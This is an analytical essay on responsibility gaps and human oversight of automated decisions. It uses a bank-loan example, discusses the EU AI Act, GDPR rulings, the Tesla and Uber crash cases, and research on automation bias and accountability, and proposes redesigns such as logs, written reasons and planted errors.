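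A machine that keeps learning after it is sold doesn't fit this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to traffic in an office building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, because the lift had changed its own settings. Errors are also unavoidable in a system that learns by trial and error. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such machines to be responsible for what they do. He argues that society must either give them up, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap that traditional concepts can't bridge.

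The argument generalizes too quickly from the particular failure. The manufacturer could not have predicted this delay, but it could have predicted that a learning lift would sometimes leave someone waiting, and could have programmed a maximum wait of five minutes. Matthias accepts that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but calls this "a different point", though it may be what matters most to someone harmed by the lift. The argument is also weaker for legal liability than for blame, since strict liability doesn't require control over the particular failure.

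Matthias was not writing about joint decisions. In another of his examples, a program diagnoses lung cancer. He considers having an expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but rejects this because the program is meant for places with no senior pathologist. The bank, by contrast, has an officer, and its scoring model usually stays the same until an analyst refits it. If there is a gap, it arises because the officer has the authority to stop a bad decision but lacks the time or information to recognise one.

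In a 2023 interview with The Irish Times, Matthias said that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple. This is a different difficulty from the one he described in 2004, because it is about how to make someone answer, assuming we can identify who should.

### The moral crumple zone

Sometimes people find someone to blame too easily. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a complex automated system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Elish writes in a 2019 paper, quoted in The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, that the human may likewise bear "the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities".

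One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots then stalled the plane. Elish argues that an account centred on pilot error hides how automation shaped the situation the pilots suddenly had to handle, though she doesn't deny that they made mistakes.

A crumple zone and a responsibility gap can occur together, since the person who last touched the controls is an easy scapegoat. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) cites John Danaher's point that people may look for a scapegoat when nobody is a fitting target for blame.

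But the nearest person is sometimes partly to blame. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety operator had been looking at her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but prosecutors did not charge Uber. She could have watched the road, so she had more control than the term "crumple zone" suggests. Yet Uber had given her the kind of job Bainbridge warned about, watching a system that rarely needs intervention. Federal investigators also criticised the company's safety culture.

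A fair judgement depends on what the person could have done with the time, training and information they had. If a hospital blamed one physician in the heart-sound trial for not noticing that the machine was failing, it would be blaming her for something most of her colleagues also missed.

Removing all blame from the person at the controls would also have a drawback. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found in a 1999 review that people who expect to justify their decisions often think more carefully, though only under some conditions. The bank could ask its officer to explain how he checked the file without holding him responsible for every error in it.

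### Several gaps and one common remedy

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people use "responsibility gap" for at least four problems. The examples in the last column apply their definitions to lending.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom others can fairly blame | Everyone has a good excuse for not noticing the wrong balance |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their reasons to others | The officer can't tell the plumber why her score was low |
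| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their actions to a public forum | A state lender can't explain a model that a private company runs |
| Active responsibility | People who are aware of their duty to prevent harm, and able and willing to fulfil it | Analysts improve the model's accuracy but never ask who corrects old data |

Matthias described only the culpability gap. None of the four gaps requires a machine that learns, because a large bureaucracy that uses paper forms can produce them. But opaque software can worsen them by making harm harder to foresee and decisions harder to explain.

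Distinguishing the gaps helps in judging proposed remedies, because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. One common proposal is for an organisation to accept responsibility in advance. Some makers of self-driving cars have promised to take responsibility for accidents their cars cause, and the philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens have proposed that a person of high standing could do the same for autonomous weapons.

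The bank could promise to compensate any applicant it refuses because of wrong data, whoever or whatever made the mistake. The plumber would then be paid without having to prove who was at fault. The promise would also encourage active responsibility. If the bank expected 50 such mistakes a year at £3,000 each, preventing them all would save it £150,000 in compensation.

But the bank could also decide that paying £150,000 is cheaper than fixing the data, and carry on as before. A promise to pay also doesn't settle who is to blame. If an officer refuses an applicant out of prejudice, a director can pay her and apologise on the bank's behalf, but that doesn't make the director prejudiced or the officer innocent. The applicant may still want an explanation from the person who refused her.

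### Whether explanations help someone answer

In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue that a person often needs to know a system's reasons before he can answer for a decision based on its advice. They start from the common view that a person is morally responsible for what he does only if he is in a position to know what he is doing, in the respects that matter.

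In one example, a hiring system recommends rejecting April, a Black woman, and Herbert, the human resources manager, follows the recommendation. The system is biased against Black women, but an independent body has accredited it, so Herbert reasonably trusts it. He knows that he is rejecting April but has no way to know that he is discriminating against her, so he is not responsible for the discrimination. If an explanation showed that her race and gender had lowered her ranking, ignorance would no longer excuse him.

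In a second version, Herbert has already put April among his top three candidates, but the system leaves her out of its top three. The system may be biased, or it may have learned that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Without an explanation, Herbert can't tell which, so his choice is arbitrary whichever judgement he follows. Baum and colleagues see this as a dilemma, because the advice is pointless when it matches Herbert's judgement, and he can't answer for the decision when it doesn't.

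Both halves of the dilemma are weaker than they look. If a person and a machine make different errors, they are right more often when they agree than either is alone, so the files they agree on need less checking. When they disagree, the choice need not be arbitrary, because the machine may usually be right in such cases, and that would be a good reason to follow it. Baum and colleagues concede that track records can help in this way, but point out that these records are often equal or hard to establish. An employer, for example, rarely learns how the people it rejected would have done. Telling April that the system is usually right would also be a poor answer, because she wants to know whether it was right about her.

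A more serious problem is that the explanation may not give Herbert the knowledge he needs. A system can discriminate through a proxy, such as April's university or postcode. Baum and colleagues expect proxies to look suspicious or irrelevant, so that Herbert would at least start to doubt the recommendation. But in the loan experiment described earlier, explanations did not help participants notice bias through a proxy. Herbert might then become a crumple zone and take the blame, because the list of factors would make it look as if he should have known. Baum and colleagues partly allow for this, saying that if he lacks the background knowledge to recognise a proxy, the responsibility may lie with whoever failed to prepare him for the job.

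Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, worry that explanations may lead people to blame the software for a decision and overlook its developers. When we blame people, we respond partly to their reasons for acting. Software that gives reasons after a decision may therefore look like an agent that acted on those reasons.

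Explanations may also shift blame to the person who received the decision. If the bank tells the caterer that she would have got the loan with £5,000 less debt, it can sound as though the result was up to her. But she didn't choose the cut-off, and she may be unable to repay £5,000. Lima and colleagues call this a false sense of control and warn that developers could exploit it to avoid responsibility. They prefer models that people can read from the start, because these draw more attention to the developers' choices.

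The two arguments are compatible, because Baum and colleagues ask who can fairly bear responsibility, while Lima and colleagues are mainly concerned with whom people will hold responsible. Herbert might deserve blame even if the public blamed the software. The evidence for Lima and colleagues' argument is indirect. They cite studies finding, for example, that people blame AI systems for bail decisions about as much as they blame human judges. They present these studies as evidence that people blame machines whether or not the machines give explanations, which leaves open whether an explanation increases the blame. Even if it does, people may not blame the machine's developers any less.

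### Whom people hold responsible

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues come closer to testing this in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026). They asked 200 people online to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000, with advice from an AI. About half of the participants also saw which features had influenced the advice. The researchers had altered some of the data so that the AI was right only half the time. After the task, participants rated how responsible the AI was for the outcome.

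Participants who found the AI more transparent held it more responsible. Those who held it more responsible were also more likely to give up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can shift responsibility towards the AI and so encourage over-reliance. But the correlation between seeing the explanations and holding the AI responsible was only 0.10, which accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in the ratings. With 200 people, a correlation that small could easily be due to chance (p is about .16).

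The stronger correlations are between people's ratings and their behaviour, and the researchers assigned neither at random. Someone who had just let the AI change her mind had an obvious reason to call it responsible, so the behaviour may have influenced the rating. The researchers also defined responsibility as causing the outcome, which is different from deserving blame for it. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that explanations make people blame machines.

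A person who overrules a machine may face more blame than one who worked without it. Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist whose patient was suing him for missing a brain bleed or lung cancer (*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, *NEJM AI*, 2025). In the brain-bleed case, nearly three-quarters sided with the patient if an AI had found the bleed. A little over half did so if the radiologist had used no AI, and about half if the AI had missed it too.

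The AI thus made the radiologist look worse when it was right, but did not clearly protect the radiologist when it made the same mistake. A radiologist who knew this might follow an AI's warning against their own judgement and order unnecessary tests. When the researchers told participants how often the AI raised false alarms, the share who sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case fell to about half. Jurors may therefore judge a radiologist more fairly if they know how often a reasonable doctor would have to overrule the AI. However, these participants read a short description and did not hear witnesses or discuss the case with other jurors.

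In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury divided the fault for a fatal crash between a driver and a manufacturer. In 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla.

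The jury set compensation at $129 million, and Tesla's 33 per cent share came to about $43 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately. Tesla was therefore ordered to pay about $243 million, although the jury found the driver twice as much at fault. Later that month, Tesla asked the trial judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

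The jury assigned most of the fault to McGee, but he doesn't fit Elish's description well, because he had pressed the accelerator and taken his eyes off the road. His mistake didn't excuse Tesla, either. The plaintiffs argued that the company had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had exaggerated what it could do. The jury therefore had to judge decisions Tesla had made long before the crash, as well as what McGee did in the last few seconds.

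## Building accountability into the system and the organisation

Six years after the crash, the jury in the Tesla case had to work out who had decided what. A bank can settle much of this in advance by choosing who will have to explain a refusal and giving that person the time, information and authority to do it. Laws in the European Union and elsewhere now require parts of this arrangement.

### What the AI Act requires

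The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. The Act splits oversight between the provider, who develops a system, and the deployer, who uses it. The Austrian regulator RTR explains in *Deployer obligations* that the provider supplies the tools for oversight and the deployer assigns people to do it. A bank that builds its own scoring model has to do both.

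Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret and reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, tell people when it is used in decisions about them, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Banks keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires.

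The duties in both articles were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. The National Law Review reports that the new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices. A bank that starts using a model before the new date need not comply unless it later changes the model's design significantly. Public authorities must make their existing systems comply by August 2030.

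Telling overseers about a system's limits may change their behaviour very little. Buijsman describes a 2019 experiment by Ming Yin and colleagues in which people told that a model was 95 per cent accurate agreed with it 81 per cent of the time, while people told that it was 60 per cent accurate agreed with it 75 per cent of the time. Warnings about automation bias have had mixed results. In a 2000 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, training about this bias made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but no more likely to notice events that the computer had not reported.

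In the same experiment, Skitka's two-person crews made as many of these errors as people working alone. This result is relevant to Article 14's rule that two people must separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. But the crews worked together, and separate checks leave less room for each person to rely on the other.

### What a refused applicant can find out

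Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part a high-risk system played in a decision that seriously affects them, and of the decision's main elements. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), argues that these explanations must let people challenge the decision effectively.

The plumber might not be able to use this right today. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, and the postponement does not cover the chapter that contains Article 86. But it does cover the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so a bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet and the right therefore doesn't apply. Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already grant the same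 right, so AlgoSoc expects it to remain secondary to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that the law authorises. If a bank relies on contract or consent, an applicant can still put her side of the case, contest the decision and demand that a person intervene. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

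Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank might put an officer at the end of the process and claim that the article no longer applies. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA refused to tell her how it weighted her data, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the duty to provide the information would fall only on the lender, which does not have it.

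The Court set no threshold for "strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The ruling concerned a score that one company sent to another, so it does not directly settle what happens when a bank officer approves refusals made by the bank's own model.

In February 2025, the Court ruled on what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be sufficient, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the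 information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

The United States takes a different approach to credit. Under the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender that refuses an applicant must give her the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It may not simply say that her score was too low. The duty is the same whether a person, a machine or both made the decision, so a lender cannot avoid it by adding an officer who approves whatever the machine decides. But the rule does not require a lender to have anyone reconsider the case. Spatola reports that states including Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are adopting frameworks that require human review of AI in their own agencies.

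### The case against relying on overseers

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some stress that officials may overrule the machine, and some require officials' involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies ask, and that the policies make matters worse because the promise of oversight helps an agency justify a flawed system and lets the agency and its supplier avoid responsibility for it.

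Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the decision is suitable for one and produce evidence that its planned oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan. Walter (2023) similarly concluded, about the draft AI Act, that human overseers are worth using only where someone has proved that they prevent harm in the case at hand.

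The best evidence against Green's pessimism comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, 2020) examined how staff responded when a technical fault caused the software to miscalculate some scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with other information about each family, whereas the heart-sound physicians had only the sound and mostly failed to notice that their machine was deteriorating.

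People can therefore sometimes catch a machine's errors, which is compatible with Green's proposal to find out where they can. It is harder for him to say what counts as passing the test. The loan officer in the earlier example is more accurate with the model than he would be alone, but less accurate than the model by itself. He fails if the purpose of oversight is to make fewer mistakes than the model. But the purpose may instead be to give the plumber someone who can hear about her maintenance contract and change the decision, and his average accuracy doesn't measure that. An agency would have to state the purpose before running the test.

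Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept many of Green's criticisms but reply in effect that the policies define oversight too narrowly. In their framework, the officer checking one file in real time is only the first layer. The systemic layer involves finding patterns across many files and changing the model or the way people work, and the compliance layer involves enforcing legal duties. A fault that no officer could see in a single file, such as a slow rise in defaults, may be obvious to an analyst who looks at ten thousand. Under the framework, oversight is effective only if it makes harm less likely or less severe. The framework is still a proposal, as Gaube and colleagues applied it to four cases, including hiring and insulin delivery, but did not measure whether it prevented harm.

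### Whether having to answer improves judgement

All these arrangements assume that people decide better when they know they must account for their decisions. Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review found that this depends on what they know about the audience and when they learn of it. People think hardest and most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, cares about accuracy, and is interested in how people decide rather than in particular outcomes.

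Under other conditions, the effect can reverse. People who know the audience's opinion shift towards it, and people who have already committed themselves look for ways to defend what they did. Even careful people may give weight to irrelevant details, because they try to use all the information in front of them. Suppose the bank's manager is known to hate bad loans and calls officers in only when a borrower defaults. Officers then know the manager's view, answer only for results, and are questioned long after the decision. They can easily avoid those questions by refusing more applicants, since nobody learns which refused applicants would have repaid.

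*Accountability and automation bias* (2000), by Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, tested the idea on people working with a computer. Students performing simulated flight tasks made fewer errors of omission and commission when they had to answer for the accuracy of their decisions or for their overall performance. In an earlier experiment led by Mosier, telling professional pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference, presumably because their profession had already made most of them feel accountable. Those who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people.

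Uneven blame can also make people defer to a machine that they think is wrong. Suppose an officer must choose between two answers, and he puts the chance that the model is wrong at q. A mistaken override costs him three times as much trouble as a mistaken acceptance. He avoids the most trouble by overruling the model only when

q × 1 > (1 − q) × 3,

that is, when q is above 75 per cent. For accuracy alone, the threshold would be 50 per cent. An officer who is 70 per cent sure that the model is wrong will therefore follow it. The mock jurors who blamed a radiologist more when an AI had found the bleed would create the same pressure. The bank could relieve it by reviewing a random sample of all decisions and applying the same standard to officers who followed the model as to those who overruled it.

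### Matching duties to control

A fair bank would hold people accountable only for what they could have done. The framework by Gaube and colleagues lists what an overseer needs in order to notice a problem and act on it. The table applies the list to the officer who had two minutes for the plumber's file.

| Condition | Question for the bank | The officer's position |
|---|---|---|
| Information is available | Could he see that the card balance was out of date? | The draft gave a total, with no dates |
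| He can detect it | Would he have noticed it in the time allowed? | Probably not in two minutes |
| He can interpret it | Did he know that old balances can linger in credit files? | Yes, if his training covered it |
| He is able to act | Did he have the authority and skill to change the draft? | Yes, on paper |
| Acting is feasible | What would it have cost him to stop and check? | He would have missed his daily target |

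The officer controlled little besides the final click. The branch manager controlled the target, and whoever configured the agent decided that the draft would show totals without dates. The bank should therefore ask the manager about the target and whoever configured the agent about the missing dates. Spatola likewise argues that a formal right to override must be workable in practice.

Naming more people does not always help. In their hiring case, Gaube and colleagues found that two officially designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. Each duty therefore needs one named person. The developer might answer for how the agent reads credit files, the bank's analyst for error rates across all files, the manager for workloads, and the officer for checking the points on his list. According to the privacy professionals' association IAPP, in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs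 will miss*, companies often produce an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. Such a chart shows job titles and reporting lines, but not who was responsible for a particular check, such as confirming the date of a card balance.

### Recording what people saw and why they decided

A log lets a reviewer reconstruct the decision. To be useful to the plumber, it would need to record the model version, the data as it stood that day, the draft, when each page appeared on the officer's screen, any source he opened, and the changes he made. Article 26 covers only the logs that the AI system generates automatically, which may include the score but nothing about what the officer read. Even a complete log can prove only whether he opened the credit file, not whether he understood it.

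Asking people to write down their reasons is better supported than most of these measures, although the evidence comes from medicine. In 2016, Daniella Meeker and colleagues published a trial with 248 clinicians in 47 American practices. For some of the clinicians, the software asked for a written justification whenever they prescribed an antibiotic for an infection that antibiotics don't treat. It placed the justification in the patient's record, where colleagues could see it, and if the clinician left the box empty, it recorded that none was given. Inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2 to 5.2 per cent with this prompt and from 24.1 to 13.1 per cent in a control group, so the fall was seven percentage points larger with the prompt.

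The antibiotics trial shows that asking for reasons can change decisions, but the software asked for a justification only when clinicians made the choice it was meant to discourage. A bank that asks officers to explain only their overrides likewise discourages overrides, including correct ones. It could ask for a short reason whether the officer follows or overrides the score, at least for refusals. The trial did not test this, and officers who follow the score might soon enter a stock phrase such as "agree with score". A reason that names a fact in the file, such as the date of the balance, is harder to give without looking at the file.

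### Planting errors

Airports already test baggage screeners by inserting pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags, then telling the screeners that the weapons were a test. The practice addresses people's tendency to miss rare targets, which Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated in 2005. Their volunteers searched cluttered pictures and missed 7 per cent of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did.

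In later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback kept the miss rate down when targets became rare again. But people found more targets mainly because they became more willing to report one, which also produces more false alarms. A bank that plants errors in drafts should therefore also count how often officers reject good drafts.

Planted errors also give an estimate of the real errors that people miss. Suppose the bank plants 20 errors, and an officer finds 15 of them and 9 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, then

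real errors in total ≈ 9 / (15/20) = 12,

so he has missed about three. The estimate is rough. With only 20 planted errors, the 95 per cent interval for his detection rate runs from 53 to 89 per cent, which puts the total between about 10 and 17. At forty files a day and one planted error in every fifty, it would take five weeks to plant those 20. Monthly scores would therefore be too noisy for ranking officers, though the bank could combine several officers' results to check whether its two-minute limit was workable.

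### Letting the applicant contest the decision

The plumber knows that she has paid off her card, but neither the officer nor the agent does. Giving her a way to object provides the bank with information that no internal check would supply. This works only if someone with authority to change the decision reviews the case. Ideally, the reviewer should be an officer who has not seen the first verdict, like the tiebreaker in the confirmation tree.

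Most people don't object, however. The health research organisation KFF found that insurers in the US Medicare Advantage programme wholly or partly refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed against 11.7 per cent of the refusals, and 81.7 per cent of those appeals succeeded at least in part. The people who appealed probably had stronger cases than the rest, so this doesn't mean four-fifths of all refusals were wrong. But even if only one in ten of the uncontested refusals was wrong, more than 280,000 wrong refusals went unchallenged, about as many as the appeals overturned.

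A bank that waits for complaints will therefore miss many of its mistakes, especially those affecting people who lack the time or confidence to object. It can learn more from each complaint by treating it as a sign of a fault that may recur. If the plumber's card balance was out of date, the analyst can search for other refusals that relied on the same source.

### One wrong refusal, before and after

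In the original loan office, the plumber receives a letter that mentions her "overall level of debt", and the bank keeps only the score and the decision.

Now suppose the bank redesigns the process. The draft shows the date and source of every debt. Officers get ten minutes for each draft refusal and record one fact they checked. In its letter to the plumber, the bank lists the debts it counted, says it would have made the loan if she had owed £5,000 less, and names the person to contact. The officer may still miss the old balance, but the plumber recognises the £5,000 at once. A second officer corrects the file and approves the loan.

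| Question about the refusal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Which figure was wrong? | The plumber can't tell what to dispute | The plumber, from the letter |
| Where did it come from? | Nobody, because the draft gave only a total | The developer, from the source and date in the log |
| What did the officer see? | The officer, if he remembers | His supervisor, from the log |
| Why did he approve the draft? | The officer, after the fact | The officer, from the reason he wrote that day |
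| Why did he have so little time? | Nobody has to say | The manager, who sets and signs off the time limit |
| Did it happen to anyone else? | Nobody has checked | The analyst, by searching for the same source |
| Who can put it right? | The plumber has to find out | The second officer, named in the letter |

The new arrangement takes more time. Forty files at two minutes each take 80 minutes. If ten of them are draft refusals and get ten minutes each, the total doubles to 160 minutes. The bank could recover some of the time by letting the model approve clear cases without an officer.

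Studies have tested some parts of this redesign, mostly outside lending. They tested written reasons with clinicians, accountability with students and pilots, and frequent targets plus feedback with volunteers. Named duties, logs of what the officer saw and the layered framework are still largely proposals, and none of these studies tested the whole package. The redesign could also backfire if the bank logged only the officer. The bank would then have a minute-by-minute account of his mistake but no record of who set the two-minute limit, making him even easier to blame. The log should therefore include changes to targets, cut-offs and data sources, with the name of the manager or analyst who made each one.
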